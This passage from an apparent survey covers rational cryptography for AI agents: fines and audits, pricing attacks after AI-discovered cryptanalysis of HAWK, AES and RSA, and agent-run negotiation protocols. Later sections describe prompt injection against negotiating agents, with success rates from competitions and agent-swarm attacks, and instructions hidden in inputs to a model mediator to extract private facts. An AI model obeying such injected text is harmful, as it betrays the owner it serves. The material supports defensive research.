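The attacker's payoff depends on which breaches a simulator would need to imitate the attack. Garay and colleagues weaken the mediator by adding two commands. One breaks privacy by revealing what the output would be for trial inputs, before the attacker settles on its real ones. The other breaks correctness by replacing the honest agents' output. The attacker earns a fixed amount for each kind of breach the simulator has to use, and loses some payoff for each agent it controls. If several simulators can imitate an attack, the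 lowest payoff counts, so the attacker earns nothing for a breach that a better simulator could avoid. The protocol is secure if no attack earns noticeably more than the attacker could get with the original mediator.

Suppose that ten agents run the protocol and each costs 1,000 dollars to take over. Garay and colleagues' theorems then give these results:

- If breaking privacy is worth less than 5,000 dollars, a secure protocol exists against an attacker who chooses its victims in advance. It is fully secure while most agents are honest, and its output stays correct even when most are not. To break privacy, the attacker must take over at least five agents, which costs more than it gains.
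- If breaking correctness is worth less than 2,000 dollars and the two breaches together are worth less than 8,000, a secure protocol exists even against an attacker who chooses victims during the run.
- If each breach is worth more than 5,000 dollars, some functions have no secure protocol.

When security is impossible, a designer can still choose the protocol that minimizes the attacker's profit. Suppose there are two agents, each costs 1,000 dollars to take over, and the breaches are worth 6,000 and 8,000 dollars. Garay and colleagues describe a protocol that chooses at random which agent gets its output first. An attacker who has taken over one agent has an advantage only half the time, so it earns at most $6{,}000/2 - 1{,}000 = 2{,}000$ dollars, and for some functions no protocol can lower that limit.

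Most of these results require only bounds on the attacker's payoffs. The designer can also build the protocol from fully secure parts without noticeably raising what an attacker can earn. If a part is secure only against a rational attacker, Garay and colleagues can only bound the loss. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) addresses the harder task of building a rational protocol from such parts.

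Unlike Halpern and Pass, Garay and colleagues don't make the attacker's payoff depend on how much computing it uses. They also assume that agents outside the attacker's control are honest, which may not hold in a market where every agent serves its own owner. Psomas and colleagues describe a blockchain protocol that is secure with an honest majority but not stable once every participant follows its own interests.

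### Deposits, audits and repeated offences

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 use the weaker requirements. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) replaces full simulation with "utility-dominated emulation", which compares what the participants earn in the real and ideal executions instead of everything they see. This comparison is enough to show that nobody gains by cheating in the auction.

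*SettleFL* (2026), a system for paying people who jointly train an AI model, has one version that relies on cryptographic proofs and another that relies on fines. The second needs participants to check each other's claims, but they may prefer to skip the checks to save themselves the cost.

Rewards for challengers can cover the cost of checking, but they weaken the fines for cheating. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) studies systems in which successful challengers share part of a cheat's deposit. If the deposit is 10,000 dollars and five challengers each spend 100 dollars, the reward must be at least 5 percent of the deposit to cover their costs. If the reward is 50 percent, a cheat who secretly controls four of the five challengers gets back four fifths of it, or 4,000 dollars.

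For audits, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses another form of the detection formula. If a cheater gains $G$ when it escapes and pays a fine $R$ when caught, the probability of detection must be at least $G/(G+R)$ to deter cheating. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the fine must be at least nine times the gain. But if the cheater can secretly repeat the random draw five times and keep the best result, the chance of detection falls to $0.1^5$, and the fine must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

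A fine large enough to deter one offence can be too small to deter many. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies markets where providers run large language models for customers. A provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model. To deter this, the market requires a deposit from the provider, recomputes a random sample of the provider's answers, and confiscates part of the deposit if it finds a mismatch.

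Suppose that cheating saves 1 dollar per round, the deposit is 500 dollars, the chance of an audit is 1 percent and the fine is 20 percent of the current deposit. The expected fine is $0.01 \times 0.2 \times 500 = 1$ dollar, so cheating in one round gains nothing. After one fine, the deposit falls to 400 dollars and the expected fine to 0.80 dollars, but cheating still saves 1 dollar.

Shang and colleagues calculate that providers in three existing systems could raise their profits by 1.5 to 8 percent in this way, although all three systems pass the one-round test. Confiscating the whole deposit at the first offence would prevent this. They propose a milder remedy, combining more frequent audits after an offence, fines that depend on reputation and delayed access to deposits.

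In other cases, a single offence can earn money round after round. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) considers committees whose members each hold a share of a decryption key, for example to keep bids sealed. Suppose any three members can leak the key, the leak earns them 300 dollars per round between them, and money loses 1 percent of its value per round of waiting. The leak is then worth $300/0.01 = 30{,}000$ dollars in total. If larger groups would earn no more, each member has to deposit 10,000 dollars, rather than the 100 dollars a designer would ask for after considering only one round.

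### When the designer has the payoffs wrong

Weaker protocols are attractive for AI agents because full security can be too expensive. Shang and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs of a large language model's output cost orders of magnitude more than running the model, so a market may have to choose between fines and no protection. Many AI agents also have identifiable owners who can put up deposits. Cryptography alone can't guarantee two agents a fair exchange, however much they spend.

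But these protocols depend on facts about the attacker that a simulation proof doesn't need. Katz doubts that designers can always know the players' payoffs. In Groce and Katz's protocol, a moderate mistake is enough to undo the guarantee. Suppose that being the only one to know the answer is worth 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the agent can sell it to a third party. Honest use of the mediator is still the best choice, because guessing now earns 3/8 on average, less than 1/2. But with $p = 0.2$, stopping in the first round earns

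$$0.2 \cdot 1.25 + 0.8 \cdot 0.375 = 0.55,$$

which is more than the 0.5 for finishing. A designer who knew the true payoff could have chosen $p = 0.1$, which lowers the profit from stopping to about 0.46.

Punishment may also have little effect on the attacker. If an agent's owner can replace a banned account for a small fee, $\alpha$ is close to $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.495$, the protocol has to catch 99 percent of cheats, and it then saves little compared with full security. An attacker who has hijacked someone else's agent loses nothing when the market confiscates the owner's deposit, so only certain detection will deter it. An AI agent that disregards its owner's losses while pursuing its task may ignore a fine that would deter the owner.

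The damage from such mistakes depends on which property the designer has left to incentives. If a protocol is fully secure except that players may stop early, an attacker who ignores punishment can deprive the other side of its output but can't read that side's input or change the result. Under covert security with a deterrence factor of 1/2, the same attacker may get the secret half the time. The honest party still detects the cheating in the other half, because Aumann and Lindell's definition covers every feasible attacker, whatever its goals. For a seller whose price limit matters for years, this chance of detection is a poor substitute for secrecy, so fairness is the safer property to leave to incentives.

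## Can an AI attacker's computing limits be known and priced?

A designer can misjudge what an attack costs as easily as what it earns. The cost depends on the hardware an attacker can buy, the best algorithm it knows and the price of finding a better one. Suppose breaking a key takes $10^{15}$ steps with the best published algorithm and 1 dollar buys $10^{12}$ steps, so the attack costs 1,000 dollars. On hardware that is ten times cheaper, the attack costs 100 dollars. If the attacker spends 5,000 dollars on research and finds an algorithm that needs only $10^9$ steps, the first key costs a little over 5,000 dollars and each later key costs a tenth of a cent.

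In Halpern and Pass's theory, the complexity function includes the price of hardware, and $p$-robustness allows for a limited fall in that price. The theory has no term for the best known algorithm, because players in a machine game can choose any program, including ones nobody has written yet. Searching for a program doesn't lower a player's utility unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

### Why a new algorithm is not a speedup

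The protocol can survive cheaper hardware if the equilibrium with the mediator has a large enough margin. Suppose honest use of the mediator remains an equilibrium when costs fall by up to a factor of 20, and the simulator needs at most twice as much computing as the attack. If the cost of running every program then falls tenfold, the equilibrium with the mediator can withstand a further twofold fall. The theorem requires only this twofold margin for a simulator with precision $2t$, so following the protocol remains an ε-Nash equilibrium.

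A new algorithm is a program that players could have chosen all along, and the complexity function had already fixed its complexity. Its discovery changes only what people know, so every program's complexity stays the same. If the algorithm makes attacking the protocol profitable, then honest play was never an equilibrium, and the designer was wrong to think it was.

If an attacker learns to decrypt the other side's messages, the attack may have no feasible simulator, and then no choice of $p$ helps. $p$-robustness compensates for a simulator that uses more computing than the attack, and it is a condition on the game with the mediator, where there is no encryption to break. Treating the discovery as a speedup of the old attack alone may therefore not help the designer, even though the discovery may speed up different programs by different factors.

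The computational version of the theorem therefore needs a hardness assumption, which covers unknown algorithms as well as known ones. Protocols with perfect or statistical security don't need one, but a new algorithm may still find the secret from information outside the protocol. For example, if someone discovered a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the zero-knowledge proof for that problem would reveal as little as before, but anyone could compute the prover's secret permutation from the two public graphs.

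### What it cost to find an attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, and that the model usage cost about 100,000 dollars. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and the published literature. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK's security depends, and mostly advised on how to organise the work.

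An attacker who wants HAWK's secret key has to find unusually short vectors in a lattice. Van Gent and Pulles proved in 2025 that a suitable symmetry would make this much easier, but nobody knew of one in HAWK's lattice until Mythos found it. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the symmetry reduces the attack on the HAWK-512 version from work on the full lattice of dimension 1,024 to searches in dimension 257.

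Anthropic estimates that the attack cuts the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations. The technical paper gives different figures for each call to the lattice solver, which fall from $2^{62}$ to $2^{38}$ under one cost model and from $2^{74}$ to $2^{52}$ under another. The attack recovered working signing keys from two HAWK-256 challenges within a few hours on one server. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from $2^{150}$ to at most $2^{108}$ operations, which is still infeasible. NIST records that the submission team has withdrawn the scheme.

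To see what this means for a designer, suppose that each operation costs $10^{-10}$ dollars.

| What the attacker uses | Cost of breaking one HAWK-256 key ($) |
|---|---|
| The old algorithm | 1.8 billion |
| A successful search, then the new algorithm | 100,027 |
| The new algorithm after publication | 27 |

A designer who priced the attack using the old algorithm would have overestimated its cost by a factor of about 18,000, even for an attacker who had to pay for the research. If the complexity function includes that research, publication lowers the cost of a program, here by a factor of more than 3,600. For an attacker with a single target, a forged signature worth 50,000 dollars would not have justified the research, but it would justify running the published attack.

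*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* puts the going rate for a publishable result at 100,000 dollars and a week. This is a weak basis for a price because it comes from two successful searches at one company. An attacker can't know in advance which searches will succeed, and so must also pay for the ones that fail. If one in twenty succeeds, each success costs 2 million dollars on average. The 100,000 dollars also leaves out the researchers' time.

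Access to the model matters too. Mythos was unreleased, so most attackers could not have bought the search at any price. But a second, weaker attack on HAWK appeared in the same month, using a different mathematical approach. Its author credits it to GPT-5.6 with minimal human guidance. Keeping one model private would therefore not have kept HAWK safe for long.

Reports of failed attacks would make it easier to estimate the resources an attack requires. In November 2026, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess newly discovered attacks. Xinhua's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) reports that the group asks AI laboratories to disclose which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much computing and research effort they spent on each.

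Suppose laboratories disclosed that 30 independent searches for an attack on one scheme had failed, each costing 100,000 dollars. If each search had a 10 percent chance of success, the probability that all 30 would fail was only about 4 percent. The true chance is therefore probably lower than 10 percent, and an attacker using the same methods should expect to pay more than a million dollars for a success. But copies of one model may all fail for the same reason, which may not apply to the next model. Anthropic notes that a year before the HAWK result, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

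### AES and RSA-896

The same sum bought much less progress against AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Mythos improved the best attack on seven rounds, which dated from 2013. That attack guesses nine bytes of the key, then compares fingerprints of encrypted data with a huge table. Mythos devised a fingerprint that does not depend on one of those bytes, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. The new fingerprint takes longer to calculate, so Mythos also found ways to speed up the calculation.

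The running time fell from $2^{99}$ steps to between $2^{89.3}$ and $2^{91.4}$, roughly 200 to 800 times fewer. But the attacker still needs encryptions of $2^{105}$ messages it chooses, which is more than the steps in either attack. A variant that balances time against data lowers the overall complexity from $2^{99}$ to $2^{96.3}$, or about 6.5 times. Even at $10^{-15}$ dollars per step, $2^{89.3}$ steps would cost about 760 billion dollars. The result doesn't affect the full ten-round cipher.

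Mythos found the main idea and refined the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) calls verification the new bottleneck, since models produce convincing wrong results more readily than right ones. This bottleneck slows designers who want to know their safety margin more than it slows attackers, who can run an attack to see whether it works. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out that code can check immediately whether a proposed key decrypts a message.

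Mythos has produced other practical attacks, including one on 13 rounds of LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best previously published attack on 13 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ units of work. The new one needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, but nobody could have predicted an improvement of this size from the falling price of hardware.

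The factoring of RSA-896 is closer to a speedup. RSA-896 is an 896-bit number published as a challenge to find its two prime factors, and much of the internet's older encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring larger numbers of the same form. In *RSA-896*, the cryptographer Stephen Weis (2026) lists the factors, which were found with Claude on 19 September 2026. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to running about 1,100 GPUs for the full ten days. Claude made an existing method cheaper to use.

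We can estimate what the same method would cost for larger keys. For a number $N$, the running time of the number field sieve, the best known general factoring method, grows roughly as

$$\exp\!\Big((64/9)^{1/3}\,(\ln N)^{1/3}\,(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\Big).$$

By this formula, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much, or a trillion GPU-years. Hardware that is ten times cheaper would let an attacker break many more 1,024-bit keys, but only a better algorithm could make a practical difference to the security of a 2,048-bit key.

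In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the computing needed to forge 1,024-bit RSA signatures and found a less compute-intensive way to factor such keys, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) puts the saving in computing at a factor of 3.5. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure.

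### Security at a stated budget

With the new attack on HAWK, an attacker can break the smallest version in an afternoon. The attack still takes exponential time, though, so HAWK's status is unchanged under the asymptotic definition of security, which concerns only what happens as keys get longer.

*Concrete security* avoids this problem by putting an upper limit on an attacker's probability of success for a given key length and budget. The table shows this limit for an attacker who has 10,000 dollars and pays $10^{-15}$ dollars per guess, assuming the chance of success grows in proportion to the number of guesses. The last column assumes a new algorithm that halves the exponent, so a 128-bit key takes $2^{64}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$.

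| Key length | Guessing keys | Guessing on hardware ten times cheaper | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| 128 bits | $3\times10^{-20}$ | $3\times10^{-19}$ | 0.54 |
| 256 bits | $9\times10^{-59}$ | $9\times10^{-58}$ | $3\times10^{-20}$ |

Cheaper hardware multiplies the probability by ten, and a slightly longer key makes up for it. The new algorithm turns a hopeless attack on a 128-bit key into one that succeeds more than half the time. Doubling the key length restores the original security. HAWK's designers could have done roughly that, but longer keys would have removed much of the scheme's efficiency advantage over its rivals, which was its main attraction.

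These probabilities can replace the unspecified "negligible" error in the computational theorem. Suppose a key protects a million-dollar prize and guessing the key is the only way to cheat. An attacker who spends $10,000 wins $8 on average against an 80-bit key, but about $540,000 against a 128-bit key with the new algorithm.

For most protocols, the number is harder to get, because the proof only links the protocol to a hard problem, and the protocol may be easier to break than the problem is to solve. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) discusses this for Kyber, the scheme behind the encryption standard ML-KEM. Kyber's documentation describes the theorem that connects it to a lattice problem as a "non-tight reduction", meaning that a successful attack on Kyber would give only a much slower or less reliable way to solve the lattice problem.

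Suppose, for illustration, that no affordable program solves the problem with probability above $2^{-60}$ and that the proof loses a factor of $2^{40}$. The proof then guarantees only that an attack succeeds with probability at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. With 100 million dollars at stake, the attacker's expected gain could be as high as about 95 dollars. The actual risk may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that.

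An attacker can also avoid the hard problem if the scheme built on it has a flaw. In Naskrecki (2026), *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, AI agents proposed and tested attacks, and a researcher judged the results. Eight published constructions failed to deliver what their designers had promised, each because of a fault in the construction, not in the hardness assumption. One was a commitment scheme. Such a scheme should hold the sender to a single message, but this one let the sender open a commitment to any message. In several cases, a simulator or a calculation of errors or parameters used the wrong probability distribution. Three other targets withstood attack, though their guarantees are narrower than a reader might assume.

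*CryptanalysisBench*, a set of code-breaking problems for language models, led to similar discoveries. Schneier (2026) reports in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that models found a way to recover keys from an encryption scheme called SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. The attack on SpoC works against the complete design with its 128-bit key and needs only two queries. A designer who estimated the computation needed for the attack from the number of possible keys would have been wrong by a factor too large for any margin for cheaper hardware to cover.

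### What changed in November 2026

Kyber's designers based their security estimate on the observation that the best known attacks don't use the special structure of its lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems by an unreleased version of Claude, one of which describes how a quantum computer could exploit such structure. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports the review group's assessment that the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations, even against the lowest security levels of ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. According to the group, the attack gives conventional computers no new advantage, and the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

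So the best practical attack on these standards still takes as much computation as before. But the designer should be less confident that this will last, because the review group expects researchers to make the method more efficient and considers it an open question whether improved versions could ever break the standards. About 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare already relies on ML-KEM.

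The group recommends using the highest security level a system supports and combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had an independent 5 percent chance of being broken within ten years, the chance of both being broken would be 1 in 400. Independence is a less safe assumption now that laboratories can use the same model on both schemes, which separate groups of specialists used to study.

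Designers also can't be sure that the best published attack is the best one anyone has. Xinhua reports that on 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about countless rumours of techniques held by AI laboratories, some of which would be an immediate threat if true. Three days later, Aaronson wrote that the rumours had no solid information behind them but were impossible to dismiss entirely.

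A rumour that a laboratory could break 2,048-bit RSA probably grew out of six AI-generated papers from Google Research. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) cites Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the security company Ledger, who explains that the papers prove the running time of the number field sieve without unproved assumptions. They don't contain a faster method. If anything, such a proof makes the estimates for larger keys more reliable, though it doesn't rule out a different, faster algorithm.

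### Do AI agents respond to the price of computing?

Even a correct price deters only attackers who take it into account. In a machine game, the player is whoever chooses the program. When a company pays for an AI agent to search for attacks, the company is the player and the agent is its program. The agent can ignore costs as long as the company considers them. If the company lets the agent decide how much to spend, the agent's behaviour matters too.

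Anthropic's account of the AES work gives some idea of that behaviour. At first, Claude would not engage with the problem, saying that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting. Claude then rewrote its instructions to look for new ideas and made some progress on six rounds. After the researcher suggested seven rounds, Claude worked for three days with only three more substantive messages, in which the researcher insisted on a hard and original result. Claude eventually produced a billion tokens, the word fragments in which model usage is measured.

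None of these messages changed the price of a token, so a player who compared a known reward with a known cost would have behaved the same way before and after them. But they may have changed Claude's estimate of the reward, since the researcher asked for something worth publishing, or of its odds of success, since one message compared it to a top researcher. The initial refusal was arguably the better economic decision for an attacker, since spending 100,000 dollars produced no usable attack on AES. The episode shows that encouragement can greatly change how much an agent computes, but not whether prices would.

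Other evidence casts doubt on the assumption that players know what every program does and what computing resources it needs. During the work on HAWK, one copy of Mythos rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another copy found how to use it. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), models had to recover a secret from AIM2, a component of the signature scheme AIMer. Some set up the right equations but handed them to a general-purpose mathematics library, which ran out of memory or failed to finish. Models that wrote their own compact solver for the same equations succeeded. The unsuccessful models had no reason to prefer the more demanding program. They misjudged the resources it needed, and the theory doesn't account for such mistakes.

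The primality game could provide a cleaner test if the experimenter kept the prizes fixed, charged an agent for each step of computing and varied the charge. At the prices used earlier, a player who weighs costs stops testing and declines at about 2,300 bits. If the charge doubles, the switch should come at about 1,840 bits. An agent that still tests numbers up to about 2,300 bits is ignoring the charge. The experimenter should also vary the wording of the instructions at a fixed charge, since the AES episode suggests that an agent may respond to their tone.

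Until such tests show that agents reliably respond to costs, the priced-player model describes the people who pay for the agents better than the agents themselves. This may be enough when an attack requires an expensive search, because someone has to approve the spending. It is less reassuring when an agent already has a large budget and an instruction to succeed.

A designer can allow for such an agent by choosing key lengths according to what an attacker could afford instead of what an attack is worth. If each guess costs $10^{-15}$ dollars, a 71-bit key protects a million dollars from a rational attacker, but an agent that ignores costs and has 2.4 million dollars can try every key. Trying every 128-bit key would cost about $3\times10^{23}$ dollars, so it doesn't matter whether the agent cares about money, provided that nobody finds a better algorithm.

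## Can protocols run by language models meet the definition?

A long enough key protects the honest side of a protocol only if that side runs the prescribed program. Cryptographers assume this program is fixed code. In an *AI-mediated protocol*, a language model chooses the inputs, writes the messages or acts as the mediator. How well the definition of security fits differs greatly among these three arrangements.

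### A model chooses the number and code does the rest

Suppose the buyer's agent is a language model that reads its owner's instructions, analyzes the market and chooses a number. It passes the number to ordinary cryptographic software, which exchanges all the messages with the seller's software and returns the price. The software can meet the definition just as it can for a human buyer. In the equivalence theorem, the model's number is the player's input, and everything else the model has read counts as extra information.

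As Halpern and Pass explain it, the theorem takes the input as given. Suppose the owner will pay at most 100, but the model misreads the instructions and enters 130. If the seller's limit is 120, the midpoint rule sets a price of 125 and the owner loses 25. The software computed the midpoint correctly, and the owner would have lost the same amount with a mediator. The equilibrium result doesn't apply, because entering 130 was not a best response with the mediator either.

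In this arrangement, the seller's messages go to code that only computes with them, so nothing the seller sends during the run can manipulate the model. But the seller may have written a product description that the model reads beforehand, and that text could influence the number. The owner can limit the damage by having the software reject any number above 100, which would also have caught the mistake. The model should have no access to the software's keys or memory, because anyone who manipulated the model could then reach them too.

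The guarantee protects less if the model submits a series of offers instead of one number. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer with a secret budget of 3,000 dollars who offers 2,600, then 2,850, then 2,950. Even if cryptography hides the budget, the shrinking steps point to a limit near 3,000. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between 2,000 and 8,000 dollars. Three kinds of trained attacker estimated the budget to within about 300 dollars in 82 to 83 percent of cases, whereas always guessing the middle of the range would come that close in about 10 percent.

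The simulated buyers all followed the same type of concession formula, so attackers may do worse against real agents. Adding random noise to the offers cut the attackers' accuracy to between 33 and 40 percent, though these attackers had trained only on negotiations without noise. The noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97 to 90 percent. Simulation-based security doesn't require such noise, because a mediator that passed on the same offers would leak just as much.

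### Models that negotiate in free text

Suppose both agents are language models that write to each other in plain English until they agree on a price. To apply the definition, a designer has to specify what a mediator would have told each side.

The mediator could announce only the price. But if the seller's agent then mentions a private fact, such as that its owner is moving house, no simulator that knows only the price can reproduce the conversation, so the protocol fails the test even if the fact was harmless. If the mediator instead passes on every message unchanged, the protocol is automatically secure, because the simulator can forward the messages too. That guarantee is worthless, since this mediator leaks whatever the agents write. A useful mediator would pass on only what the agents need to tell each other, but in open-ended negotiation the two sides have no agreed rule for deciding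 what that is.

For narrow tasks, a designer can write such a rule. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that knows why a user is unavailable and a coordinator that only needs a meeting time. The designer lists possible replies, such as the full reasons, a summary or a single free slot. The system then chooses the least revealing reply that still lets the coordinator schedule the meeting.

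Xu and colleagues measure leakage in a way that resembles simulation. They compare how often an attacker guesses the private fact when it sees both the messages and the public result with how often it does when it sees only the result. If an attacker guesses the private reason in 40 percent of cases from the meeting time alone, and in 70 percent when it also sees the messages, the excess leakage is 30 percentage points. A simulation proof must show that this excess is negligible for every feasible attacker. Xu and colleagues report the largest excess among five attackers and limit their privacy claims to those five.

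Messages can reveal a fact without stating it, so removing sensitive words is not enough. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) counts paraphrases, confirmations, denials and selective edits to a document as disclosures. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark for negotiations among several agents, scores hints as partial leaks. For example, an agent that denies its limit is above 150 but won't say whether it is above 100 has considerably narrowed the range of possible limits.

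*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents reveal by having another model read an agent's reply and guess its owner's private facts. A judge scored each guess from 0 to 1, and important facts counted up to three times as much as minor ones. For example, if the guesser finds a price limit with weight 3 but misses a deadline with weight 1, the leakage is 75 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 11 percent and GPT-5.5 averaged 19 percent. Training against a guesser reduced the leakage of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 37 to about 6 percent. These scores are for single replies, so a long negotiation may reveal more.

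### When a message takes over an honest agent

The definition of security and the equilibrium theorem both assume that honest players run their prescribed programs whatever messages they receive. A *prompt injection* is text that an outsider plants in the material an agent reads, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. For instance, the buyer's message could contain a passage that gets the seller's agent to reveal its limit.

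A designer can describe this attack in two ways, and the guarantee fails in both. If the prescribed program is "this model with this prompt", the seller's agent has run it faithfully, but the protocol is insecure because the attacker obtains the limit and no simulator can get it from the mediator. If the prescribed program is "negotiate in the seller's interest", the message has put the seller's agent under the attacker's control. The attacker then controls both players, and the definition guarantees nothing when no player is honest.

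*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker with 200 tries at 0.5 percent each would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

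Attackers do much better when they adapt to the agent's responses. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models with prompt injections written for web-browsing agents. The unaltered injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise the text each time, it succeeded on 31 percent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 percent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 percent against the other five. It succeeded against all seven models on more than a quarter of the tasks.

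Newer models resist prompt injection better, but not reliably. By autumn 2026, injections written by people in such competitions succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, then let 16 cooperating AI agents search for injections, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 66 scenarios, and the other six models each did so in 10 or fewer. However, the researchers had switched off the extra defences that surround the Gemini models, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than obviously malicious ones.

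*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) traces the weakness to models' inability to tell instructions they should follow from those embedded in untrusted data. Well-written cryptographic code doesn't have this problem because it never treats a message as an instruction.

### A model as the mediator

The two agents could give their private information to a third model and let it announce the result, instead of negotiating. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for tasks too loosely defined for ordinary cryptographic protocols. For example, two research groups could find out whether their projects overlap without describing them to each other. They would agree in advance on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs (lists of projects) and the permitted outputs (yes or no).

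For this to work, the model must keep no memory of earlier runs. The system around it must control where information can flow and let the parties check that the agreed model and prompt are in use. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task, so the parties must assume that an initial check has ruled out backdoors. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that current technology meets these requirements only partly. They also call the guarantees heuristic, in part because human language is often too imprecise to specify which function the model should compute.

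Restricting the output gives the strongest protection. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whatever the model does, as long as nothing else leaks, such as the time it takes to answer. But the restriction doesn't control what that bit reveals. One group could slip an instruction into its list of projects, telling the model to answer yes if the other group is working on a particular protein. Over 20 such runs, it could learn 20 facts of its choice. The mediator that both groups wanted would not reveal these facts, so no simulator could reproduce the answers.

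Restricting the inputs can prevent this attack. In Shumailov and colleagues' simplest example, two people want to know who is richer, and each enters a 32-bit number, which is too short to contain an instruction. But this task doesn't need a language model, because ordinary secure computation can compare two numbers efficiently. Tasks that do need one mostly have free-text inputs, where an attacker can hide instructions.

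Shumailov and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model of the time, to check whether proposed colourings of 1,000 small graphs gave neighbouring vertices different colours. It was right in only 35 percent of cases, but it wrote correct code for the check more often. Today's models are far more capable, so the 35 percent figure is out of date. The observation about code is still useful, because the parties can inspect the code and run it in a secure protocol. This is the first arrangement again, where a model does the preparation and code handles the secrets.

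Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version of the idea with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models run in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that its owner can't read and that produces signed evidence of which program ran. This hides the inputs from the owner, but it doesn't stop the model from revealing them in its answers. When Duddu and He asked manipulative questions about confidential documents, two of the three models disclosed sensitive details every time.

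They then retrained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check the answers and rewrite suspicious ones. Disclosures fell to at most 3 percent for manipulative questions and at most 5 percent for questions that asked for the details indirectly. Duddu and He describe these guarantees as empirical. At a rate of 3 percent, an attacker who asks 100 questions can expect about three disclosures, which is too many for the error to count as negligible in cryptography.

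### Replacing the model's host with cryptography

Once the parties fix a model's weights, prompt and method of drawing random numbers, the model is an exactly defined function. In principle, a secure protocol can therefore compute it in place of a trusted host (*secure computation*), and the equivalence theorem can apply to that protocol. In a *proof of inference*, by contrast, one party runs the model, sees the inputs and proves to the others that the output came from the agreed model.

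The table compares both methods with trusted hardware. Duddu and He measured the overhead of trusted hardware and cite the figure for secure computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) provides one of the two figures for proofs, which it measured on an older system called zkLLM. The other is from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

| Method | Who can see the inputs | Model | Reported cost |
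|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Nobody, if the hardware is sound | 7–9 billion parameters | 2–3 seconds per answer, or 10–41 with checks |
| Secure computation | Only the party that supplied them | 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per token |
| Proof with zkLLM | The party running the model | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per run |
| Proof with Sable | The party running the model | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |

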